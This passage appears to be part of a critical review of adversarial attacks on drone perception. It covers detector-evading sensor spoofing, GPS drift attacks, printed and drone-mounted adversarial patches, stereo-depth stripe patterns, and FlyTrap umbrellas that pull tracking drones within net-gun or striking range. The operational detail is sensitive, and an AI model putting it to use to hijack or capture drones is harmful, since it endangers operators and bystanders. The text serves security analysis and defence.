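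In the first task, the drone followed a vehicle around a square course, and the attack drew it up to about 3 metres to one side. In the second, the drone tried to land on the moving vehicle and ended up 1 metre from the marker. Both distances were measured when the real vehicle left the camera's view, so they don't show how large a deviation the attacker could hide. The second distance is probably smaller because a drone about to land sees less ground. The introduction to *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes the drone as landing in the wrong place, but the results give only the 1 metre distance, not a touchdown point.

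Over ten runs per task, both detectors raised alarms about 1% of the time, the same as without an attack. Khazraei and colleagues then varied the size of the initial gap. The second column below is a rough calculation that puts the whole gap in the roll angle and ignores air resistance. The other columns are the measured detection rates:

| Initial gap | Time to drift 1 m | Following, statistical | Following, LSTM | Landing, statistical | Landing, LSTM |
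|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 s | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.5 s | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 s | 26% | 55% | 55% | 79% |

The detectors limit how fast the attacker can work. Raising the initial gap from 0.01 to 0.1 brings the drone a metre off course in about a third of the time, but raises the detection rate from around 1% to between 26% and 79%. These rates appear to be averages over all checks during the attack. If so, even 26% means an alarm at about every fourth check, which an operator would be very unlikely to miss. Reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the attack take ten seconds longer, with no measurable difference in detection.

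A limit on speed is still somewhat useful. By the same rough calculation, a hidden attacker could shift a drone less than half a metre in the three seconds it takes to pass a building, but would have plenty of time if the drone followed a vehicle for ten minutes.

### When only the images are false

Khazraei and colleagues also falsified the images and left the GPS and IMU readings alone. This is closer to what Ad²Attack does, and the detectors did much better. The paper gives two sets of results, one for each task, but its captions and its text disagree about which is which. The columns here follow the captions, and the text has them the other way round:

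| Deviation | Landing, statistical | Landing, LSTM | Following, statistical | Following, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | – | – | 17% | 17% |
| 0.2 m | 1% | 5% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.3 m | – | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0.4 m | 79% | 42% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.5 m | – | – | 81% | 67% |
| 0.6 m and more | 100% | 100% | – | – |

At a deviation of 0.4 metres, the statistical detector caught the attack 79% of the time in one task and 65% in the other. Both figures support the objection to image-only attacks, at least for this simulated system. The LSTM did no better at this deviation than the much simpler statistical detector, and in one task it did far worse.

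It is less clear why the detectors could notice a false image at all. A camera measures where the vehicle is relative to the drone. If a false image puts the vehicle 0.4 metres too far left, the drone moves 0.4 metres left, and its GPS and IMU correctly measure that movement. The readings would look much the same if the vehicle had turned left. To flag them as inconsistent, a detector needs independent information about where the vehicle should be, such as a known route or a limit on how sharply it can turn. Khazraei and colleagues attribute the detections to the mismatch between the drone's true position and the position implied by the image, but they don't say what assumptions about the vehicle their detectors used. Without such information, the detector on a drone following an unpredictable target might miss a false image that changes slowly.

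### Does this apply to attacks on neural networks?

The false image shows the marker in the wrong place, so accurate marker software reports the wrong place, and the attack doesn't need to exploit any weakness in it. The software in these simulations contains no neural tracker, but an accurate neural tracker would make the same report. The 2022 theory explicitly covers neural networks whose error stays small near the normal operating point, so the result also applies to neural trackers that meet this condition.

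An adversarial perturbation is harder to hide in this way because it has to make the network report a specific position and size in every frame, all following the calculated path. Ad²Attack and the attacks on DroNet don't give the attacker that control. SPARK comes closer, but on drone video the box stayed within 20 pixels of the chosen path in only about half of the frames. If a frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 10 metres of ground, 20 pixels are about 16 centimetres, and an error that jumps by that much from frame to frame might itself raise an alarm. The attack by Yoon and colleagues can also aim for a chosen false box, but they didn't falsify the other sensors' readings to match.

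Whether a detector would notice Ad²Attack on its own depends on how the box moves. In the made-up example used earlier for that attack, the box slid 5 pixels and shrank by 3% per frame. At 30 frames per second, with the same 10-metre view, the slide looks like a target walking off at a plausible 1.2 metres per second. The shrinking is implausible because the box would lose 60% of its width in one second, as if the target had moved from 10 metres away to 25. A simple check on the target's apparent speed could catch that, though an attacker could respond by shrinking the box more slowly.

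A fault detector is even less likely to notice an attack on DroNet. The network outputs a steering value and a collision probability, and neither is a position that the software could compare with GPS. A drone that obeys a wrong steering value flies as its software commands, so its GPS and IMU readings fit the expected motion. A detector that compares readings with commands could therefore raise no alarm before the drone hits a wall. Detecting such an attack requires checking the image itself, as some defences against printed patterns do.

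Khazraei and colleagues also give their attacker far more access than most attackers would have. The attacker reads and replaces every image and sensor reading in real time, has an accurate model of how the drone moves, and uses the current rotor commands. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic defend such assumptions as worst-case analysis, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a detector can't guarantee. They also note that an attacker may be unable to produce the required images physically and would then have to alter them in software.

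*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* concludes that the attack stays hidden from "any anomaly detector", but Khazraei and colleagues tested only two in their simulations. The paper's definition of a detector also includes programs that check images for signs of editing. The researchers didn't try one on their pasted images or test whether a person watching the video would notice anything.

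### Falsifying GPS alone

The attacker needs little of that access in a follow-up study, *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024). The attacker changes only the GPS readings, without a model of the drone, so that the false position drifts away from the true one at a constant speed. An accelerometer can't distinguish steady motion from rest, so the drift affects the IMU readings when it starts, but after that they are almost the same as those of a drone on course.

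In simulation, a drone under attack while flying a square route with sides of 100 metres ended 10 metres from its intended endpoint. The drift speed was 0.05, presumably in metres per second. If so, drifting 10 metres would take 200 seconds. Over 5,000 simulated runs, two detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raised alarms about as often under attack as in normal flight. A slower drift is again harder to detect but takes longer to carry the drone significantly off course.

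The proof covers a drone that navigates by GPS and IMU, and the simulated drone used no camera. A camera that recognised a landmark at a known position could expose the drift, unless the attacker falsified its images too. Falsifying multiple sensors together is therefore still the harder and more relevant case for a drone with several independent ways to measure its position.

### Tests of detection and recovery on real drones

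The clearest later test on a real drone concerns an attack that makes no attempt to hide. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, whose team includes Khazraei and Pajic, corrupted the IMU readings of a real quadrotor by injecting false values into its flight software. Such attacks can crash a drone within seconds. Their detector compares the IMU with a separate estimate calculated from rotor speeds, position and heading. Because it adds up residuals over time, it can also catch errors too small to trigger an alarm at once:

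new total = max(0, old total + residual − b).

Suppose b is 1 and the alarm threshold is 3. A steady residual of 1.2 adds 0.2 to the total at every check and triggers the alarm at the sixteenth. Normal residuals average less than b, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

In real flights, the detector responded within 0.024 to 0.065 seconds on average, depending on the type of attack. The software then stopped using the IMU, braked the drone and steadied it in a hover. Under repeated half-second attacks, the hovering drone strayed at most 0.272 metres from its target position, compared with 0.048 metres without an attack. With a blower producing a wind of 3 metres per second, the maximum was 0.473 metres. Most work on image attacks lacks such flight measurements. However, these tests used an indoor motion-capture system instead of GPS, and the attacker did not interfere with that system.

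*MARS* also suggests that the chi-squared detector in the 2023 study was not a very demanding test. In simulation, with a 1% false-alarm rate, a standard chi-squared detector caught one type of IMU attack 79.2% of the time, in an average of 1.5 seconds. The new detector caught it 99.8% of the time, in 0.024 seconds. According to *VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), older detectors miss subtle attacks because they don't separate ordinary sensor noise from a lasting error, so their thresholds have to be loose. *VIMU* filters out rapid noise, which allows tighter thresholds.

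Both improvements work against an attacker who keeps a steady error just below the threshold, but the attack by Khazraei and colleagues leaves hardly any steady error to add up after the initial jump. Rotor-speed sensors wouldn't expose it either, because the attacker calculates the false readings from the drone's real rotor commands, so the imaginary flight fits the rotor speeds. *MARS* also relies on position and heading readings, which that attacker falsifies. Meng and colleagues didn't test their detector against such an attack.

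*SpecGuard* (2024) comes closer to the problem of hidden attacks. It was tested on real vehicles, including one drone, and each vehicle flew or drove ten missions under obvious attacks and ten under stealthy ones. It recovered twice as often as DeLorean, the best earlier method in its comparison, but needed twice as much processing. Attacks on the barometer, which measures height through air pressure, caused no violations of the mission's requirements because GPS and a downward-looking motion sensor could still supply the height. An attacker who also falsified those two sensors' readings to match the barometer's would remove this backup.

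Other methods depend on similar backups. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that receives a false GPS altitude, detects that it doesn't fit the control commands, and returns to a safe height using predictions from a physical model. A slow drift that fits the commands would not trigger this response. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed without assuming that any particular sensor is reliable, though a filter of this kind still needs some reading that contradicts the false ones. It kept a real drone safe during a sensor attack that caused unsafe flight without the filter.

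An outside position reference can provide that contradiction. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), the attacker slowly shifts the satellite-derived positions of a group of drones. With a shift of 1 centimetre per second, the error reached 3.6 metres after 400 seconds. When some of the drones had their own position reference, the error stayed near 0.5 metres for the whole group, because the other drones could correct their positions using measured distances to their neighbours. But when all the references drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple detector caught the attack only 12% of the time. A version that used data from before the attack caught it 97% of the time.

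## Printed patterns placed in the drone's view

An attacker with no access to a drone's software or video link can still place an adversarial patch in its camera's view by printing it on a board, a billboard or, in *FlyTrap*, an umbrella. The attacker can't control every pixel this way, because the patch's appearance in each frame depends on the drone's position, the lighting and how well the printer reproduces the pattern.

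### What a printed pattern has to survive

Two early results, both described in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), made printed attacks plausible. Kurakin and colleagues found that some subtly altered images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. Brown and colleagues computed a small, conspicuous patch that caused wrong labels wherever it appeared in a picture. They did not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene.

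A digital perturbation changes many pixels slightly. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them as much as ink and light allow. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, write this limit as

pixel in the frame = dark + pattern × (bright − dark),

where the pattern runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and "dark" and "bright" are the values that a black and a white print would have at that spot. If black ink appears as 0.15 and white paper as 0.75, a pattern designed with the full contrast of 1 reaches the network with a contrast of only 0.6. In deep shade it has less.

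Distance also weakens a patch, because at twice the distance it covers a quarter as many pixels. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, by Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, also accounts for the perspective of a drone's camera.

The usual remedy is to compute the patch for many views at once. The attacker pastes it into a large set of stored images at different sizes and positions, adds noise to imitate the printer and camera, and minimises the average error. The patch then keeps working as the view changes, though its effect is usually weaker. A patch that works in edited images may still fail when printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) examines the step from edited images to printed patches for networks that find vehicles in aerial images.

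Many patches aimed at drones wouldn't affect flight even if they worked perfectly. Hanfeld and colleagues cite an attack on a bridge-inspection drone, whose network marks damaged areas but has no influence on the controls. For their own attack, they chose a network that steers the aircraft.

### A second drone that carries the patch

The target is a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone that follows a person using a network called PULP-Frontnet. From each 160 by 96 pixel frame, the network estimates how far ahead the person is, how far to the side, how far up or down, and which way the person is facing. The flight software then moves the drone to keep the person in the centre of the view. PULP-Frontnet has no output to indicate that nobody is present, so it outputs a position even when only a sheet of paper is in view.

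Hanfeld and colleagues mounted their patch on a second drone, which can keep it at the same place in the victim's image as the victim moves. A patch on a wall would slide out of view. With the patch held in place, the network keeps detecting a false person, for example one metre ahead and one metre to the left, and the victim keeps moving left. The false person moves with the victim, so the victim never catches up. By contrast, in the earlier example of a tracking box held 30 pixels off its target, the drone turned a little and stopped.

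The attacking drone can carry up to four patches on the sides of a box and turns to show a different one. For each false position it needs a pattern and a placement, meaning where in the victim's image the patch appears and how large it is. The optimisation looks for the patches and placements that minimise

the average distance between the chosen false position and the position the network reports.

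The gradient of this distance shows how to change each patch pixel, as in a digital attack. It also shows whether moving or enlarging the patch would help, because the pasting step is differentiable.

With several patches, the method must also match each false position to a patch. For each position, it gives more weight to the patches that already come closer to it. If one patch misses by 0.2 metres and another by 1.0 metre, their weights are proportional to e^(−0.2) and e^(−1.0), or 69% and 31%. Training therefore concentrates on the first patch for this position, and the second can specialise in another.

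### Joint, split and hybrid optimisation

Hanfeld and colleagues compared three ways to run this search. The joint method adjusts patches and placements together at every step. It is fast, but it can get stuck at a placement that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The split method improves the patches first, then the placements, and tries many random placements to avoid getting stuck. The hybrid method starts with a joint search and then refines the placements with the same random trials. The baseline, called the fixed method, computes patches for random placements that never change.

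In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, the forerunner of the flight study, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) computed a single patch for two false positions and tested it only on stored images. The hybrid method's error was 42% lower than the joint method's and 4% lower than the split method's. In the later study, which used two patches, these advantages shrank to 14% and 0.5%.

Neither comparison used the version of the network that flies. The Crazyflie runs a quantised PULP-Frontnet, whose weights are rounded to whole numbers to suit its small processor. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the test on this version with a single patch. They computed each patch either on the original network or on the quantised one. The errors below are distances, apparently in metres:

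| Method | Patch computed on the original network | Patch computed on the quantised network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Joint | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Split | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Hybrid | 0.053 | 0.051 |

The joint method has the lowest error here, but the last three figures in the right-hand column are too close to rank because they differ by at most 0.005, and their standard deviations range from 0.012 to 0.024. The joint method is also about ten times faster than the other two. Hanfeld and colleagues prefer it for that reason, although their conclusion names the hybrid method as the best.

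The difference between the two columns matters more for a real attack. Both networks have the same design and nearly the same weights, yet the split method's error is four times as large when the attacker computes the patch on the original. Even a small mismatch between the attacker's copy and the drone's network can therefore make a patch much less accurate, though it hardly affected the joint and hybrid methods. The study doesn't include the much harder test of a different network. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compute a single patch meant to work on networks unknown to the attacker, but for robots, not drones.

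The attacker's control also weakens as the number of false positions grows. The attack worked well for up to four positions, but errors rose when Hanfeld and colleagues added positions more than half a metre above or below the camera, which were rare in PULP-Frontnet's training images. Three patches worked clearly better than one, but five worked little better than three, so one attacking drone should usually be enough.

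In the earlier paper, an unaltered picture of a face misled PULP-Frontnet when pasted in the right place, which isn't surprising for a network trained to find people. Patches that started from three different faces reached errors of 0.024, 0.052 and 0.040, compared with 0.099 from a white square and 0.053 from random noise. Hanfeld and colleagues conclude that starting from a face helps, but one of the three faces did only about as well as noise. Although the finished patches don't look human, they may work partly because the network mistakes them for people. A flight test with a plain photograph of a face on the attacking drone would have been a useful comparison.

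### The flights with two drones

In flight, the attacking drone's software first predicts where the victim would go if its network reported each false position exactly. It picks the position that would bring the victim closest to the path the attacker wants, then calculates where the attacking drone must fly to show the matching patch at the right place and size. The attacker needs the victim's current position, its control rule, its network's weights and a calibrated model of its camera. Someone attacking a stranger's drone would have trouble getting all of these.

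The imposed path was a smooth curve that swung up to half a metre to either side, at a constant height and distance. Hanfeld and colleagues report three set-ups, with two printed patches and five false positions. They don't state how often they repeated each one. These are the victim's average distances from the imposed path:

| In the flight space | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
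| Victim and person, no attack | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacking drone | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Victim, attacking drone and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The lowest error comes from the set-up in which the attack partly failed. During the second half of that test, the victim drone responded to the person instead of the attacking drone. Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person happened to walk in a way that kept the victim near the imposed path, so the lower error isn't all due to the patch.

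The errors are also large for such a narrow path. If the imposed position swung from side to side like a pendulum, a drone hovering in the middle would be 0.32 metres away from it on average, slightly less than the lowest error in the table. The averages therefore can't show that the victim followed the curve. But they may understate the attacker's control, since a constant offset in height or distance would raise the error even if the victim copied every sideways swing. A plot of both positions over time would show more clearly whether the victim followed the curve.

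Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the large errors to drag on the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast enough to hold it in the calculated position. A bigger drone could overcome more drag, but it would be easier to notice, and anyone watching the victim would already see a second aircraft holding a board in front of it.

In the flights, a printed pattern influenced a real drone in a closed loop, and the attacker had no access to the drone's software during the flight. The paper's claim of "full control" goes well beyond this result. The researchers didn't test an onboard anomaly detector, which would probably have as little to detect as in an attack on DroNet.

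### Changing the pattern during the attack

A screen can change patterns without the whole aircraft having to turn. In *Beyond Crash*, an attacking car shows computed patterns on a rear display, monitors how the car behind responds and switches patterns to correct its steering. This brought that car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. In a physical test with a small model car and a phone as the screen, the "left" pattern turned the steering 20.5° to the left on average, and the "right" pattern turned it 13.1° to the right. Without a pattern, the steering angle averaged 1.4°.

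The same study tested a defence that smooths image regions with unusually sharp changes in brightness, which are typical of patches, before the driving network processes the frame. This took about 11 milliseconds per frame. Successful hijackings fell from 13 to 9 on 14 simulated routes, but in the four additional failed attacks the victim had already covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so counting only completed routes overstates the defence's effect. The patterns were trained to work in difficult surroundings, and they stood out strongly from the background even after smoothing.

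These results are for cars, which can't move up, down or sideways as a drone can. For drones, *Beyond Crash* cites *RPAU*, a 2024 journal article by Taifeng Liu and colleagues, on physical patches that hide objects, manipulate yaw and affect obstacle avoidance. Yaw manipulation would be directly relevant to steering, but *Beyond Crash* gives no figures from *RPAU* and doesn't describe how any aircraft responded.

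### Making a drone misjudge its own movement

Other patches interfere with the drone's estimate of its own position rather than its tracking of a target. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement by comparing each frame with the next. Drones can use it between tall buildings, where GPS is unreliable. The software adds up these small movements to get the drone's position, so an error in one step carries over into every later position.

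Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, a neural network for visual odometry, with a patch computed to push its estimated path as far as possible from the real one. In simulation, they put the patch on the side of a building, like an advertising board. They gave TartanVO the true length of each movement, reasoning that a drone can estimate it from its speed, so the errors came from misjudged directions.

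A patch made for one known flight path caused an error of 103% of the distance travelled after 10 metres, and a single patch made for all 100 simulated paths caused 80%. An attacker rarely knows the path in advance, though, so the results for new paths are more relevant. The middle columns below give the position error as a share of the distance travelled. The figures without an attack follow from the ratios that Nemcovsky and colleagues report:

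| Test | Path length | Error, no attack | Error, attacked | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new paths | 10 m | 26% | 61% | 3.5 m |
| Simulation, closed loop | 45 m | 63% | 71% | 3.4 m |
| Recorded drone flights, new paths | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% | 6 cm |

On a straight path, the software would get an error of 61% if it misjudged the direction by a constant 35°. The 26% error without an attack corresponds to 15°. Random patterns and scrambled versions of the computed patch didn't increase the error, so the patch's effect depends on how its pattern is arranged and not just on its colours or contrast.

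In the closed-loop test, a simple navigation program steered towards a destination using the position from TartanVO. The patch added about as much error as in the first test, over a path more than four times as long. But even without an attack, the drone's position error was about 28 metres after flying 45 metres. The patch made a failing system slightly worse, so the test can't show what it would do to a drone that navigates well. The simulation also covered only ten flight paths.

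Much of the patch's effect depends on its size. The simulated patch was a square 30 metres wide, about as tall as a ten-storey building, and filled 22% of the image on average. When the patch was 18.75 metres wide and filled 7.5% of the image, the error on new paths fell from 61% to 31%, close to the 26% without an attack. This is a serious obstacle for a printed attack, because few attackers can hang a 30-metre pattern, and a smaller one has to be much nearer to the drone to fill as much of the image.

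For the real-drone test in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky and colleagues (2022) added the patch to recorded video digitally, despite the paper's title. They recorded 48 short flights of a DJI Tello in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system measured its true path. Printed markers showed where a patch of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres would hang. The paper's supplement explains that they also used the markers to estimate how dark and bright a print would look in that light. The camera never filmed a printed patch, and the drone didn't react to one. Hanfeld and colleagues describe the effect as severe in both simulation and real-world experiments, but on new paths the patch added only 6 centimetres of error in the real recordings.

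A drone is also more likely to detect this attack than a false target, because its GPS and motion sensors measure the same movement that the patch causes the camera to misjudge. The attack is therefore most dangerous to a drone that relies on its camera alone. Nemcovsky and colleagues tested only the camera-based estimate.

Later attacks change the pattern or the system they target. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori move the content of a patch steadily in one direction, which makes the software misjudge the camera's movement. They tested this in simulation. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues attack programs that build a map while estimating the camera's position, so a false estimate can also corrupt the map.

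### Striped patterns and stereo depth

A pattern can also mislead a drone about its distance from an obstacle. According to *DoubleStar*, which uses light to create false obstacles, obstacle avoidance on drones and vehicles normally relies on a stereo camera. The camera has two lenses a short distance apart. Software estimates distance by finding the same point in both images and measuring how far it shifts between them. Near objects shift more than distant ones.

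Repeated stripes make this matching ambiguous, because a stripe in the left image looks the same as several stripes in the right one. Suppose an obstacle 5 metres away produces a shift of 14 pixels, and neighbouring stripes match equally well at 7 and 21 pixels. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so the software could place the obstacle at 10 or 3.3 metres. The shorter distance might make a drone brake or swerve unnecessarily, and the longer one might make it brake too late.

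In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described tests of this weakness by a team led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi. The team found it in several sensors, conventional matching software and neural networks. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could cause this kind of error if it was in the right place.

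The team used simulations, a real vehicle and real sensors, but the university reports no test on a drone. It says only that the same weakness could affect drones. That is reasonable to expect for a drone with a stereo camera, but the effect on its flight would depend on how long the false distance reading lasted, how hard the drone braked and whether it had another way to measure distance.

The university calls the vulnerability "previously overlooked", but Xing and colleagues had already reported in *DepthVanish* (2025) that striped patterns mislead stereo depth estimation. They found that computed textures repeated side by side worked in edited images but worked poorly as physical patches, and that regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective. They also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense, in real conditions. Zhao, Huai and colleagues developed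 another stereo attack for driving in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (2026), which can blend an object into its background.

According to the Florida work, ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, which makes it a safety problem as well as a security one. Rampazzi's team modified conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match, and altered the neural networks to respond differently to them. Both changes address the ambiguity, so they should help against a fence as well as a printed patch, whereas a defence that only looks for suspicious patterns might ignore the fence.

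## FlyTrap: pulling commercial drones towards an umbrella

Hanfeld and colleagues flew their patches against a palm-sized research drone. In *FlyTrap*, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, put printed patterns on umbrellas and tested them against three consumer drones. One of the umbrellas often made the drones fly towards the person holding it. The team presented the study in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference in San Diego, after showing an earlier version at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, in 2025.

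Xie and colleagues call this a distance-pulling attack. Many earlier attacks on trackers, such as Ad²Attack, aimed to make them lose the target, but an operator can recover by selecting it again. A drone that has come within reach is at greater risk. The study sets three distances as goals: 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range at which projected light can mislead a drone's stereo camera, as in *DoubleStar*; and 0.5 metres, where a person can hit the drone with the umbrella.

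### Keeping distance by the size of the box

A drone that follows a person too closely may hit them, and one that falls too far behind may lose them. According to Xie and colleagues, most real systems control the distance with the bounding box alone. The flight software stores the size of the box when tracking begins, then moves the drone forward if the box shrinks and backward if it grows.

This works because a camera sees near objects as larger:

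height in the image = f × real height / distance,

where f is a constant of the camera. Someone who is 170 pixels tall in the image at 10 metres is 340 pixels tall at 5 metres.

Suppose an attack halves the height of the box that the tracker reports. At 10 metres, the flight software receives a height of 85 pixels instead of 170, as if the person were 20 metres away, so the drone flies forward. At 5 metres, the person appears 340 pixels tall and the reported height is back to 170, so the drone stops. Continuing the attack does not bring it any closer. In general, if the tracker reports a fraction r of the true height, the following distance changes from d to r × d.

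To pull the drone further in, the attack has to make that fraction smaller as the drone approaches. These are the limits for a drone that starts 10 metres away:

| Distance to the person | True height in the image, compared with the start | Drone keeps approaching if the reported height is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 × | 100% of the true height |
| 8 m | 1.25 × | 80% |
| 5 m | 2 × | 50% |
| 2 m | 5 × | 20% |
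| 0.5 m | 20 × | 5% |

The umbrella adds another factor. It hides the person, and the tracker then puts its box somewhere on the umbrella, which is smaller than a person. Xie and colleagues write λ for the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and get

final distance = λ × r × starting distance,

where r is now the size of the box compared with the umbrella. If the umbrella is 1 metre across and the person is 1.7 metres tall, λ is 0.59. A box half as tall as the umbrella would then bring the drone from 10 metres to 2.9 metres.

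The study defines r as a ratio of areas, but its proof mistakenly uses heights. A box with half the area has 71% of the height, so with λ at 1 it would bring the drone from 10 metres to 7.1, not to 5 as the study implies. This error doesn't affect the trials with printed umbrellas, which measured the distance directly.

### Why an umbrella

Other researchers had attacked trackers with sheets of paper, a television screen and a projector. A sheet of paper is barely visible from a drone, a television is awkward to carry, and a projector needs the right light and a flat surface nearby. An umbrella is large and fairly rigid, needs no power and can stay folded until a drone appears. The person holding it can also point it at the drone and hide behind it.

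Xie and colleagues computed their patterns on trackers whose weights they had. In a step they call progressive distance-pulling, they simulated how the umbrella would look as the drone came nearer and searched for one pattern that would work throughout the approach. A nearby camera resolves finer detail, so the tracker's box can settle on a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella. With patterns made without this step, the tracker locked on to one fixed area, and the box remained a roughly constant share of the umbrella. Given the geometry above, such a pattern should pull a drone part of the way and then stop working.

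The patterns had to keep the tracker's confidence high as well as make the box small, because flight software commonly ignores low-confidence boxes.

### Results on recorded video

The researchers used a drone to film four people from above as each opened an umbrella on grass fields, car parks, bare ground and a road. The dataset has 23 training videos with 11,898 frames and 25 test videos with 13,594 frames. The team attacked MixFormer, a transformer tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN, a Siamese tracker, each with a different feature extractor.

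The study uses its own measure because precision and IoU would not show whether a drone can be expected to approach. A frame counts as a success only if the reported box lies entirely on the umbrella, covers no more than a set share of it, and meets a minimum confidence. The score is the percentage of successful frames, averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for both the share and the confidence.

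For comparison, Xie and colleagues put a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. This needs no knowledge of neural networks, and it might shrink the box simply because the pictured person is smaller than the real one. These are the scores when the attack faced people and places from its training videos:

| Tracker | Photograph | Fixed pattern | Progressive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
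| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

On average, the fixed pattern did slightly worse than the photograph, and on the AlexNet version even the progressive pattern did, although Xie and colleagues write that their attack consistently beats the photograph.

The photograph did much worse than the progressive patterns in unfamiliar scenes. In new places, it averaged 27.3% and they averaged 61.8%. With new people, the scores were 15.0% and 56.6%, and when both were new, 12.6% and 34.0%. The progressive patterns even scored higher in new places than in familiar ones. Each of these tests used only six or seven videos, so the most likely reason is that some videos were easier than others.

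In one test video, a second person walked close to the umbrella without distracting the tracker, and the box stayed on the pattern. When the box shrinks, the tracker's search region shrinks too, which leaves most passers-by outside it. But the test is weak evidence because it was a single video with the pattern added digitally.

The patterns transferred poorly to other trackers. The progressive ones scored 4.0% on average against trackers they were not made for, and the fixed ones 13.1%. The fixed pattern computed on MixFormer scored highest, at 18.2%. It happens to look like a standing person, which may be why other trackers also responded to it. An attacker therefore has to choose between a pattern that can pull a known drone all the way in and one that has some chance against an unknown drone.

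### Distance, angle and light

Xie and colleagues then had umbrellas printed and filmed them with a phone at different distances. Between 2 and 8 metres, the box covered a smaller share of the umbrella as the camera came closer to the progressive patterns, and about the same share throughout with the fixed ones, as designed.

The attack worked well up to 20 metres, about the greatest distance at which ordinary consumer drones follow people. It may also work at 30 or 40 metres, though in the *FlyTrap* slides, any box smaller than the umbrella counts as a success at that range. The phone filmed in 4K, so at such distances the attack might not have the same results against a drone whose tracker uses lower-resolution images.

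The team tested the umbrella's angle in simulation because it is hard to control outdoors. The success rate hardly changed when the umbrella pointed up to 10° away from the camera, and fell substantially only at about 30°.

The effect of light is less certain. The researchers varied brightness and contrast while computing the patterns, and UC Irvine (2026) says in its press release that the attack can work in a variety of weather and lighting conditions. But the study doesn't give separate success rates for sun, shade or dusk. According to the formula by Nemcovsky and colleagues, a print loses contrast in shade, so an overall success rate doesn't show how well the attack works in each condition.

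### Trials with the team's own drone

The researchers built a drone with a Jetson computer, a camera and a complete following program, and ran each of the four trackers on it. They report that the attack can bring the drone close enough for a net gun, a sensor attack or a crash, with a 100% success rate.

The drone never took off in these trials. For safety, and to make the distance easier to measure, someone carried it by hand along the ground, moving forward until the box had grown back to its original size. There were seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, and the percentages fit one trial from each, which would make 42 trials in all:

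| Tracker and pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, fixed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet), fixed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), fixed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet), progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet), fixed | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The first column is much less impressive than it looks. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 metres before anyone opened the umbrella.

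The last column is a far harder test, because from 12 metres the box has to shrink to a twenty-fourth of the person's true height before a drone following this rule comes within half a metre. Both progressive patterns worked every time, and the four fixed ones never did. This strongly supports the geometry and the claim that the attack has to adapt as the distance shrinks.

These trials are weaker evidence about flight. They used a real camera and a real print, and they were closed-loop in the sense that each step forward changed the next image. But a person carrying a drone has almost no momentum, doesn't tilt the camera when accelerating and can wait for the tracker to catch up. The camera was also near the ground, and the place and the person were the same as in the training videos.

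### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues flew each of the three commercial drones ten times. They had no access to the drones' trackers, so this was a black-box test. Only the umbrella with the fixed, person-like pattern computed on MixFormer worked. The patterns computed on SiamRPN failed on all three drones. The team left the progressive design out of this test because it depends on knowing the tracker.

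| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

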